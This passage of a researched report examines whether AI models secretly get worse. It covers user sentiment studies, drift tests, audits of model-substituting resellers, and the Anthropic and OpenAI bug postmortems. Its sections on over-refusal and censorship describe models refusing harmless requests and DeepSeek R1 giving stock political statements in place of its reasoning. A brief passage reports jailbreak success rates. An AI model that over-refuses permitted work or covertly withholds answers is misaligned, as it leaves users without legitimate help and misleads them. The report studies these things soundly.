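GPT-4o mini's coding may also be wrong in places. Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, on 200 posts, where five AI models and a human researcher agreed moderately well. Nobody has checked the themes or the demands in the same way. Small errors can matter a lot in a small theme, such as routing and safety. If GPT-4o mini had wrongly put 3 per cent of the other posts into that theme, more than a third of the posts in it would be there by mistake.

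The campaign affected safety because it persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. Later in August, the company wrote that GPT-5 had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with that model. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) argues that emotional attachment makes later safety updates politically and commercially harder to make. Naito found that, among 150 posts from the first two days, 78 per cent of the Japanese posts and 38 per cent of the English ones expressed attachment. Only six posts were mainly about how well the models performed.

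Naito stopped after 48 hours because, by Naito's account, OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-5 without documenting the changes, and outsiders could not tell which version they were using. After that, a change in people's opinions could have reflected a change in the model. Developers have the same difficulty when they try to tell whether a coding tool has got worse or their own expectations have risen.

Programmers may react less emotionally than the users who thought of GPT-4o as a friend, but Lai's posts about work suggest a more practical attachment. People had learned the model's quirks and built routines around them, and a replacement could disrupt those routines even if it was better on average. A developer who had spent months tuning prompts could have the same experience and call the new model "nerfed".

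### Does every new model go from praise to complaint?

Many users expect a company to release a strong model, enjoy the praise and then quietly weaken it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, one Reddit user told others to save screenshots of everything as proof for when the company made it worse a few weeks later. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), the largest of these studies, paraphrases the post.

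The researchers gathered 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities about AI, written between October 2022 and December 2025. An AI model identified which systems each post mentioned and labelled the post's attitude towards them as positive, neutral or negative. For each of 35 model releases by six companies, the researchers compared posts about that company's models before and after the release. The two periods were equally long, ranging from 25 days each for DeepSeek to 131 days each for Elon Musk's xAI.

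Opinion shifted by a statistically significant amount after 17 of the 35 releases. One would expect about two such results by chance in 35 tests. The share of negative posts fell after 11 of the 17 releases, rose after five and hardly changed after one.

| Release | Change in positive posts (percentage points) | Change in negative posts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
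| Claude 4.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| Claude 4.5 | +4.0 | −7.7 |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | +3.1 | −4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

These results show that releases do not consistently start with either praise or a backlash. But Rahimzadeh and colleagues did not test whether opinion follows a regular cycle over the life of each model, which would have required lining up the releases and tracking opinion week by week after each one. Their before-and-after comparison could miss such a cycle because praise in the first week could cancel out anger in the sixth.

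Some of the longer-term results fit the users' theory. In the 14 months or so between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, posts about OpenAI's models became steadily more negative. That could have happened because OpenAI weakened GPT-4, because people discovered its limits, or because rival models made it look worse. By contrast, the negative share of posts about Anthropic's models fell from 49 to 27 per cent between late 2023 and late 2025.

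Even a regular cycle of complaints would not prove that companies regularly weaken their models. New users try a model on easy tasks, are impressed, and move on to harder ones. If most people take about a month to do this, complaints will rise about a month after every release even if the model has not changed.

The researchers also used an AI model to sort posts by theme. The theme closest to "nerfed" covers posts in which users report a drop in quality, speed or reliability. Its share rose by 9.3 percentage points after GPT-5, by 6.8 points after Claude 4.1 and by 5.6 points after Google's Gemini 2.5. After GPT-5, users were comparing the new model with the one OpenAI had replaced, which is different from believing that a company has secretly changed a model while keeping its name.

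The complaints about Claude 4.1 are closer to that belief, and they can be partly explained. Anthropic acknowledged a bug that made Opus 4.1 perform worse from 28 to 31 August 2025. After it marked the problem as resolved, some Claude Code users said they were still getting worse results, and one wrote that Anthropic's denial worried them more than the bug did. These users may have been right about their results, since Anthropic's September postmortem also described the "sticky" routing error.

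Anthropic had also announced new weekly usage limits about two weeks before it released Claude 4.1, and the limits took effect about three weeks after the release. Before the release, people's complaints about the limits were about price and access. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that after the release, the same grievance appeared in posts about inconsistent behavior and disappointed expectations, written by users whose sessions had stopped in the middle of a task. A rise in complaints that a tool has become unreliable can therefore come partly from people who have reached their usage limits.

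### What developers blame

Rahimzadeh and colleagues print several dozen posts, paraphrased to protect the writers, including some from people who use Claude Code and other programming tools. The posts can be sorted by the four kinds of cause: a safeguard, a saving in cost or time, a fault, or a change on the user's side. They are illustrations rather than a sample, because the researchers chose them as examples of particular themes. The researchers also did not collect the replies.

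Several Claude users suspected a commercial motive. One thought Anthropic was limiting Pro users to promote the more expensive Max plan. Another wrote that the company had "nerfed" the context length. Both complaints are about value for money, though a shorter context window could also make answers worse.

Others thought something had broken. One said so directly, because the model now struggled with basic instructions it used to follow. Another described shortened answers, outages and daily limits reached sooner as a single decline since February. Those three problems could have unrelated causes, which an engineer would have to separate before fixing any of them.

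None of the printed posts about Claude blames a safeguard, but some posts about other models do. One person complained that new safety updates to GPT-5.1 were blocking personal conversations they had been having safely for months, and a Grok user believed that xAI had strengthened its filters. The posts end in December 2025, six months before Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers that flag some ordinary coding requests, so developers writing today may well blame safeguards more often.

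None of the dissatisfied Claude users blamed their own prompts or projects. One complained that Claude Code often ignored CLAUDE.md, a file in which developers write standing instructions for a project. The model may have been at fault, but the file could also have been too long or contradictory, or it could have lost its influence as the session filled with other material.

Satisfied users were more likely to mention their own part in the results. One described planning the work with Claude and approving the plan before it wrote any code. Perhaps people credit their own methods when things go well and blame the company when they don't. Developers who trace a bad answer to a vague prompt may also simply fix the prompt and have no reason to post a complaint.

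Some users said when a model got worse, but not why. One asked whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had got worse after Google's annual conference in May 2025. Another complained that the version dated 6 May was worse at everything except coding. Google had replaced the previous version that day, so the second user was right that the model had changed, whether or not it was worse. A complaint with a date is easier to check than one that only says a model has become stupid, because other people can compare the date with release notes or their own records, as AMD's AI director did in 2026 with the logs of her coding sessions.

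### Who posts, and how researchers count

Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that posts about Anthropic's models were more often negative in the Claude communities (36.7 per cent) than elsewhere on Reddit (28.7 per cent). People presumably go to a product's own forum when they have a problem with it. Users there may also know the product better and notice more faults.

Collecting posts by hashtag selects people in a different way, because everyone who posted under #keep4o had taken up a campaign's slogan. In Lai's study, ten of the 381 accounts wrote 28 per cent of the posts. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's study averaged almost ten posts each. Both researchers found little discussion of moving to another model, and only 976 of the posts in Wu's study asked for long-term preservation or independent use, which included requests for OpenAI to release the weights. These findings may understate how many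 unhappy users want an open-weight alternative, since people who had already switched had little reason to keep campaigning.

The people posting can also change suddenly. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the number of posts in the study about its models rose from 119 to 2,253. Many were by newcomers who could not get the overloaded service to respond. The sharp rise in negative posts is therefore weak evidence that existing users thought the model had become worse or more restricted.

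The number of complaints about a tool is hard to interpret without knowing how many people use it. Suppose one user in 10,000 posts about a bad session each week. A tool with a million users will get 100 complaints a week. If it grows to three million users, it will get 300, and regular readers of the forum will see complaints triple even though each user's experience hasn't changed.

Counting complaints by theme can hide complaints about restricted models if none of the chosen themes covers them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, used an AI model to sort Reddit discussions of seven chatbots into categories from a US government framework for managing AI risk. Users most often reported problems with validity and reliability. The framework has categories such as safety, fairness and privacy, but none for excessive caution. A complaint about a needless refusal would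 have to go in another category, perhaps reliability, where it would be counted with complaints about wrong answers.

AI models also make mistakes when they label posts. Rahimzadeh and colleagues checked their model against the judgement of three people on 150 posts. The model labelled 51 posts negative, and the human majority agreed on 40. It missed two that people considered negative. If the model made the same kinds of mistake throughout, Reddit was somewhat less negative than the overall figure of 38 per cent suggests. These mistakes matter less when comparing posts before and after a release, as long as the model made them equally often in both periods.

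The themes are less certain. To save computing time, the researchers divided the posts into 365 batches, had the AI model propose themes for each batch, and checked each post only against the themes from its own batch. A complaint could therefore go uncounted if the model had not proposed a suitable theme for that batch. Some themes seem to appear suddenly after a release, and it is hard to know how often this happened because people had started writing about something new, rather than because the model had not proposed the theme for earlier batches.

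## Independent tests of whether models change, are swapped or refuse too much

Developers who suspect that a model has changed can send it the same questions weeks apart and compare the answers, as researchers have done since 2023. Researchers have also checked whether resellers serve the models they advertise, and how often models refuse questions they could answer. Unlike forum posts, these tests don't depend on which users were annoyed enough to post. But a test with too few questions, or the wrong ones, can make an unchanged model look much worse, and some of the most widely shared results had this fault.

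### GPT-4 in 2023

By the summer of 2023 many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse since its release that March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions, both of which OpenAI still offered to developers. The June version did much worse at recognising prime numbers and at writing code that ran without editing.

In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers in the prime test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got full marks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it was composite. Neither version usually checked for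 divisors. The change in GPT-4's usual guess looked like a collapse in accuracy only because every number in the original test was prime.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and a gap remained: the March version scored 84.0 per cent and the June version 51.1 per cent. Their composites were easier than those of Narayanan and Kapoor, who had left out every number with a factor below 30 so that a model couldn't take shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, roughly 95 per cent of which have such a factor. The March version wrote out its steps, averaging 638 characters per answer, and could work out that 9,175 is divisible by 5. At least with that prompt, the June version no longer did this, despite the instruction to think step by step. It answered in about four characters and called nearly everything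 composite.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behavior. Capability comes mostly from the long, expensive first stage of training, which a company doesn't repeat for an existing model. Behavior depends heavily on later adjustments, which are cheap and frequent and can bring out or suppress an ability. A model may therefore still have an ability that a developer's old prompt no longer brings out.

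In Chen and colleagues' code test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed exactly as delivered fell from 52 per cent for the March version to 10 per cent for the June version. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only, and the marks stopped the programs from running. When Chen and colleagues removed them, the June version solved 70 per cent of the problems and the March version 52 per cent. There were only 50 problems, so the improvement could be due to chance, but the quality of the code had certainly not fallen sharply.

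Formatting differences could also favour the newer version. In a program that answered questions by searching Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2 to 37.8 per cent. The March version had sometimes found the right answer but written it in a form the program could not read.

A developer who complained in June that GPT-4 could no longer code was probably wrong about the model's ability, but their software may well have stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it is little comfort to such a developer that the model still has the underlying ability. They found nothing in the study to suggest that OpenAI had weakened the model on purpose, and Zaharia confirmed that the study made no such claim. In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou told Scientific American that it is very hard to say whether either GPT model was getting better or worse in general.

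### The winter break hypothesis

In December 2023 users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. Some suggested that it had learned from human writing that people do less work before the holidays. OpenAI wrote that any change "certainly isn't intentional" and that it was looking into the problem, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*

Rob Lynch, who worked at a legal data company, tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo, and Willison reposted the experiment. Lynch requested the same piece of machine learning code 954 times, half with a system prompt that gave the month as May and half with one that gave it as December. The average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, about 5 per cent less. If the date had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in four million experiments.

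Others had trouble repeating the result. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Ian Arawjo found no effect in his own attempt and objected that the lengths did not follow the bell curve that Lynch's statistical test assumes. BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes another attempt, which produced a difference that chance would match or exceed about 9 per cent of the time, above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

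The objection about the bell curve matters little with 477 answers in each group, because averages of that many answers follow a bell curve closely even when the answers themselves don't. The failed replications are not conclusive either. Lynch's figures imply that a repeat would need about 140 answers for each month to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the same difference. Even a firm result would have shown only that a single prompt produced slightly shorter code when the model was told it was December, not that the code was worse or that the difference explained people's complaints.

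### How big a test has to be

In April 2026, while developers were complaining about Claude Code, a group called BridgeMind published what looked like proof that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse. BridgeMind runs BridgeBench, which measures how often models make things up. In a widely shared post, it declared the model "nerfed", saying its score had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 per cent and its rank from second to tenth.

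According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the researcher Paul Calcraft then noticed that the first run had used six tasks and the second 30. On the six tasks that both runs included, the score had slipped from 87.6 to 85.4 per cent. Calcraft put most of the larger swing down to a single result that BridgeMind had not repeated. (The first run appears here with two different scores, 83.3 and 87.6 per cent, presumably because BridgeMind and Calcraft were using different measures.)

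Six tasks are far too few. If each task is pass or fail, one extra failure lowers the score by 17 points. A model that passes five out of six scores 83.3 per cent, but its true success rate could plausibly be from about 44 to 97 per cent.

For two separate runs of pass/fail tasks, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real change, the standard formula for the number of tasks needed is:

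n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of tasks in each run, and p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates before and after. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. For a fall from 80 to 77 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.337 ÷ 0.0009, or roughly 2,900 tasks per run. Detecting even a fall as large as the one BridgeMind announced would take about 125 tasks per run.

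Running both versions on the same tasks considerably reduces the number of tasks needed. Many coding tasks are so easy or so hard that both versions get the same result, and in a paired comparison those tasks add no noise. Suppose that 5 per cent of all tasks are ones the old version passed and the new one fails, and 2 per cent are ones the old version failed and the new one passes. The overall fall is again 3 points, but only 7 per cent of the results changed, so about 600 tasks are enough. The reduction is smaller if the same version often passes a task on one attempt and fails it on the next.

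Pairing two versions' answers to the same questions can also reveal changes that don't show in an overall score. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent between March and June 2023, but Chen and colleagues found that 12.2 per cent of its answers had changed. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. Someone who relied on the answers that went wrong would have noticed a decline well before it appeared in the average.

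A developer can run a paired test only if they saved the tasks, prompts, harness version and effort setting while the tool still seemed to be working well.

### Is a reseller serving the right model?

Some developers believe they are paying for one model and receiving another. Intermediaries, such as cloud companies that host open-weight models or resellers of access to GPT or Claude, can save money by substituting a smaller model or by storing the weights less precisely (quantization). The suspicion is easiest to test when developers use an intermediary, because an auditor can compare its answers with those from a source known to be genuine.

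Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check with few prompts whether a hosting company is serving the genuine model. For open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, an auditor can download the genuine weights. They then send the same 25 prompts, about ten times each, to the hosting company and to the genuine model, and measure how closely the answers match, character by character. If the company is serving the genuine model, its answers should resemble the genuine ones as closely as the genuine ones resemble each other. To find out how large a difference chance could produce, the auditor can repeatedly mix the two sets of answers, split them at random and measure the difference again.

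In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 services, each offering one of four Llama models, from nine companies. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's weights. With the strict threshold they used, one would expect fewer than one false alarm among 31. Some gaps were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this.)

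A failed audit shows that the answers are different, but not that they are worse. On programming problems, companies whose answers differed more also tended to differ more in accuracy, but the link was moderate. The cause could be quantization, a hidden watermark or a mistake in how the company set up the model, and a failed audit doesn't identify which. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that could affect the answers.

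Unofficial resellers seem to be a bigger problem. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 at a lower price or in countries where the official service is unavailable. It found 17 of these services, which 187 research papers had used. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models sold through three popular resellers. They used a fingerprinting tool, which tries to identify a model from its answers to carefully chosen questions. Eleven models failed the fingerprint test, and three more gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. On one set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8 per cent through Google and about 37 per cent through the resellers. The researchers treat a failed fingerprint test as evidence that a model was substituted,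 but not as proof, and they don't extend these results to the 14 services they did not test.

The resellers' models also differed on safety tests, with some scoring lower for harmfulness than the official version and others nearly twice as high. A developer who uses a reseller to avoid a regional block may therefore get a model with weaker safeguards without knowing it. If that developer then reports that "GPT-5" refuses too much or too little, readers will draw conclusions about GPT-5 from answers that may have come from another model.

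Audits have since become very cheap. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on how models respond when asked to pick a random number or a colour. Each model gives certain answers more often than others. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service.

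Suppose the genuine model picks the number 7 in 600 out of 1,000 answers, and the reseller's model picks it in 15 out of 50. If the two were the same model, the reseller's should pick 7 about 29 times. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 30,000 tries, according to Pearson's chi-squared test, a standard test for comparing counts. The method then combines the results of the five questions, giving the most weight to the clearest difference, since two models may answer four questions similarly and the fifth very differently.

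Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, in controlled tests where they knew which model was answering. For the four models whose costs they worked out, one audit took 250 requests, cost 0.3 to 4.8 US cents, and correctly distinguished genuine models from substitutes more than 99.5 per cent of the time. The method can also estimate what share of requests a reseller sends to each likely substitute, if fingerprints of those substitutes are available. In principle, a customer could use this to check how often a service falls back to a weaker model.

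The test sometimes wrongly flagged a genuine model when the researchers changed its settings, because a hidden system prompt, like a change of model, can alter which number the model picks most often. A dishonest reseller could also recognise the audit questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses this trick and others, such as substituting a cheaper model for a random share of requests.

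### Watching a closed model over time

All these audits need a trusted source for comparison. Outsiders have no such source when developers suspect Anthropic or OpenAI of serving a weaker model through its own official service, because that service is the reference. They can only compare the model's current behavior with its earlier behavior.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports hourly checks for changes in 189 AI model services from ten providers over more than four months. The researchers sent each model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to the most likely first words of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers looked for shifts in their averages. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of extra training. Checking one service every hour would cost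 about 14 US cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

The researchers report 36 likely changes at six of the providers over a combined total of about 31 years of tracking, or slightly more than one per service per year. The rate ranged from 0.8 at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. Users who suspect that a supposedly fixed model sometimes changes without notice are therefore right, at least about these hosting companies. But the method also detects new chips and software updates, so many of the changes may have made no practical difference.

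Most services don't reveal these probabilities; only 23 per cent of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a second study by the same group (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), presents a method that uses only the answers. When the software always picks the most probable word, a model normally gives the same first word each time it receives the same prompt. For a few prompts, two words are almost tied for most probable, and the answer flips between them. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same word every time. To find such prompts, the researchers sent random prompts three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. They tried the method on 131 services, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only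 the answers.

A tied prompt can reveal that a model has changed, but not whether it has become worse at fixing bugs. Public trackers try to measure this by running a coding tool on real tasks every day. One tracker, MarginLab, started after Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025. It runs the latest version of Claude Code on problems chosen so that the model is unlikely to have seen their solutions in training, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. Because it tests the whole tool, it can catch faults in the harness that a test of the model alone would miss.

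In early 2026 the tracker was running 50 tasks a day. If a tool passes about half of its tasks, chance can move a daily score by up to 14 points either way. Over a week, with 350 results, the margin shrinks to about 5 points. But some faults don't last a week. Anthropic confirmed that a fault in Claude Code's harness began on 26 January 2026 and that it removed the fault two days later. Two days give about 100 results, too few to distinguish a fall of less than about 10 points from chance.

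Some developers have used their own logs instead. Stella Laurenzo of AMD analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. VentureBeat reports that she found that from February 2026 the model seemed to reason less, gave up earlier, and more often edited code before reading it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed her main conclusion. He said one change she cited had only hidden the model's reasoning, but agreed that two others, including the lower default effort, had probably affected what users saw. Logs like these have an advantage over benchmarks because they cover real work. But that work can change from month to month, and Laurenzo had to estimate how much the model was reasoning.

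Another user worked out from logs of nearly 120,000 requests that Claude Code had begun to discard its stored copy of a conversation after five minutes instead of an hour. An Anthropic engineer confirmed that the company had made this change on purpose on 6 March, but denied that it made the service worse or more expensive overall. This result was clearer than Laurenzo's because the storage time was a setting that showed up plainly in the logs, whereas Laurenzo was trying to measure something much vaguer.

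### Refusals and political censorship

Refusals are fairly easy to count, but it is harder to decide which were unnecessary. A request for a program that tries common passwords on a login page could come from a developer testing their own site or from someone breaking into another. A fair test of over-refusal needs harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. It also needs some dangerous requests, because otherwise a model that refuses nothing would get a perfect score.

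Tests of GPT-4 in 2023 show both sides of this trade-off. Chen and colleagues asked it 100 questions that a model is not supposed to answer. It answered 21 per cent of them directly in March and 5 per cent in June. When they added a popular jailbreak, it answered 78 per cent in March and 31 per cent in June. But it also answered fewer ordinary opinion poll questions, such as whether the United States will become less important in the world. That share fell from 97.6 to 22.1 per cent. It also explained its refusals less, often replying only that it could not assist. Users who thought in June that GPT-4 had become more restricted were right, and it had also become considerably harder to misuse.

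In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) analysed 156,486 answers from 14 models from 2024 to requests, in six languages, for information about political figures. About 3.3 per cent of the answers were refusals. The rate was highest in Russian for two Russian models. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused most often when asked about Chinese figures, while Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

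The researchers sorted refusals by form, which helps developers work out what blocked them. They took an error message, or identical replies to very different questions, as a sign of a filter outside the model. Refusals worded differently each time more likely came from the model's training. Gemini returned far more errors with its filters on than with most of them off, but the two sets of answers came from different versions of the model, so the filters may not explain all of the difference.

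Some of the answers counted as refusals were probably not refusals. Models sometimes said they did not know the person, which may have been true. In one of the printed examples, Gemini replied that there were two famous people called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut, and the AI model that sorted the answers marked this as a refusal.

Noels and colleagues also looked for omissions, which users are less likely to notice than refusals. They counted an omission whenever a model left out a crime or achievement that at least 80 per cent of the models mentioned. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan refused few questions about Chinese figures but left out a lot. But most of the models used for comparison were Western, and the models that omitted most, including Claude, also tended to give shorter answers.

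DeepSeek R1 is the clearest case of a restriction that users correctly identified. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) first looked at an existing set of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive in China. OpenAI's o3-mini also declined about 83 per cent of them, because many asked for something harmful. Refusals on that set would therefore mostly have reflected ordinary safeguards rather than political censorship.

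They therefore collected prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not classify as harmful. They also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, without selecting for questions R1 censored, to measure how often it censors each topic. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics and more than 90 per cent of the questions on 86. It rarely refused openly. In 97 per cent of the censored answers in the main collection, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China. It did this even when people ran their own copies, without the filters around DeepSeek's app.

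None of these tests covered programming. Coding agents need their own test because even a very low rate of false alarms can interrupt them often. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless items, and an agent reads 500 files, messages and search results in a session. If the errors are independent, 39 per cent of sessions will include at least one false alarm. The provider could truthfully call the classifier 99.9 per cent accurate on harmless material, but a developer working on defensive security, whose files contain real attack code, could reasonably call it unusable.

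### Does safety training make a model less capable?

The belief that safety training dulls a model, or leaves it "lobotomised", is harder to test than refusals. The ideal test would compare two copies of a model on the same tasks, with both trained identically except that only one received safety training. With a closed model, only the company can run this test.

Naseh and colleagues did something similar with political censorship instead of safety training. They trained versions of Qwen, a small open-weight model with 7 billion weights, on 1,000 examples of worked reasoning, with zero to 30 censored answers about Taiwan mixed in. Thirty were enough to make the model censor its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan.

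| Test | No censored examples | 30 censored examples |
|---|---|---|
| MATH 500 (mathematics) | 84.6% | 81.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 41.9% | 43.4% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 16.7% | 20.0% |

Naseh and colleagues conclude that the censorship left performance largely unaffected. The rise on AIME was one more correct answer out of 30. The fall on MATH 500 was 17 questions out of 500, which could easily be chance, and a single censored example had lowered the score just as much. But by the formula above, a test would need about 1,900 questions to reliably detect a real fall of that size. A large loss of ability is therefore unlikely, but the experiment can't rule out a small one.

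It also found that as the researchers added censored examples, the model began to censor other Chinese topics and answered more biology, chemistry and physics questions without first writing out its reasoning. Those answers were not necessarily wrong. But working through a problem usually helps, as GPT-4's results on prime numbers showed, so training a model to give stock answers on one subject could make it less reliable on others. This is roughly what developers mean by "lobotomised", though the experiment used a small model and a crude form of training, and did not test programming.

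R1 still had the information it censored. When Naseh and colleagues made it start with its usual reasoning, it fully answered 97.9 per cent of the prompts it had censored. DeepSeek had trained six smaller models on R1's answers, and these did well at mathematics and coding but censored no more than 0.3 per cent of the same prompts. In this case, at least, the censorship was largely separate from the model's other abilities.

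## What companies found when they investigated developers' complaints

Outsiders can sometimes show that a model's answers have changed, but rarely why, while the company can check its release records, its servers and the failed requests. Anthropic published findings from such checks in 2025 and 2026, and OpenAI did so in 2025, each time after weeks of complaints from developers. Engineers found real faults in all three cases but traced none of the trouble to a safeguard on the model.

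### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

By late August 2025, developers on Reddit, X and YouTube were sharing examples of broken or contradictory code from Claude. Some speculated that Anthropic was throttling the results or had quietly changed its models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. One person in a forum thread with comments by simonw, mccoyb and naiv wrote that Anthropic had degraded the model "100% on purpose" because Claude Code had become so popular.

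Anthropic admitted the problem in stages. In its first notice, dated 29 August by IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), it said that an update to the software that runs its Opus models had made their answers worse for 56.5 hours. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought this notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. On 9 September, Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025) also reported bugs in two smaller models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. The full postmortem, published on 17 September, described three overlapping bugs.

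The routing error, which sent ordinary requests to servers meant for very long ones, began on 5 August. Anthropic later found that it affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4 at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Over the whole period, about 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

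A fault in fewer than one request in 100 can reach that many people because developers send a lot of messages. If each message has the same chance p of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n messages goes wrong is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message independently has a 0.8 per cent chance of being affected, the chance that at least one of 45 messages is affected is 1 − 0.992⁴⁵, or about 30 per cent. At the worst hour's rate of 16 per cent, the chance is almost the same for two messages.

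A developer who landed on the wrong server tended to stay there, so the messages were not independent. Suppose 1,000 developers send 45 messages each and 0.8 per cent of all the messages, or 360, are misrouted. If each message is routed independently, about 300 developers have at least one misrouted message, and most of those have only one. If each developer stays on one server, eight developers have all 45 of their messages misrouted and the rest have none. Anthropic's case lay somewhere between these extremes, and many more developers were affected at the end of August as the rate of misrouting rose. Because some developers were affected much more than others, their reports seemed to contradict each other.

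From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers caused a separate fault. The model occasionally put a few Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or made an obvious syntax error in code.

The remaining bug was in the fast approximate method Anthropic used to find the most probable candidates for a model's next word. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most probable word sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong candidates. Whether this happened could depend on irrelevant conditions, such as whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools.

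Anthropic's tests had little chance of catching the routing error early. Suppose a model passes 80 per cent of the tasks in a benchmark, each task takes one request, and every misrouted request fails. Misrouting 0.8 per cent of requests would lower the score to about 79.4 per cent. Detecting that drop reliably would take about 62,000 tasks per run, by the standard formula for comparing two runs. Claude also often recovers from a single mistake, which would make the drop smaller. Anthropic was also not yet running its quality tests continuously on the live servers, where the routing went wrong.

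The developers were right that Claude had got worse, but Anthropic said it had not reduced quality to cope with demand, as many believed. That theory has some truth, though, because two of the bugs came from optimisations meant to make the service faster. Anthropic had believed the approximate method was harmless, and it later switched to an exact one that was slightly less efficient.

Some developers remained unconvinced. The blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) describes Opus 4.1 losing track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words, and rejects the company's suggestion that this model was unaffected. The blogger cared little whether the company had meant it: "Users don't experience intent; we experience results." The postmortem later confirmed a fault in Opus 4.1, but only for 25 to 28 August. The blogger may have run into that fault,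 one that Anthropic never found, or a task that was too hard for the model. Anthropic published how many requests were misrouted but not how much worse the answers were, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the dissatisfaction the bugs explain.

### OpenAI's search for a ghost

Developers made similar complaints about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, after the company launched a new model for it, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September 2025. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer claimed to have written more than 300,000 lines of good code with Codex in August, but said that about two-thirds of tasks now hung or failed.

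Over the following months, people in the thread offered different explanations. One suspected that OpenAI had changed its prompts and restricted the models' reasoning to push everyone towards newer models. Another thought OpenAI's models had become too restrictive and objected to rules against things the company considers unethical. A third was getting excellent results and suggested that the others did not know what they were doing.

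In October the Codex team promised a public investigation, although neither its own use of the tool nor its main product figures had shown a problem. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports that the team moved everyone at OpenAI to the setup customers use and removed more than 60 internal switches that could change the product's behavior. A group of engineers then spent a week thinking of possible causes and testing them one by one. The team also trained statistical models to look for links between whether people kept using Codex from hour to hour and details such as hardware, version, time of day and customer plan.

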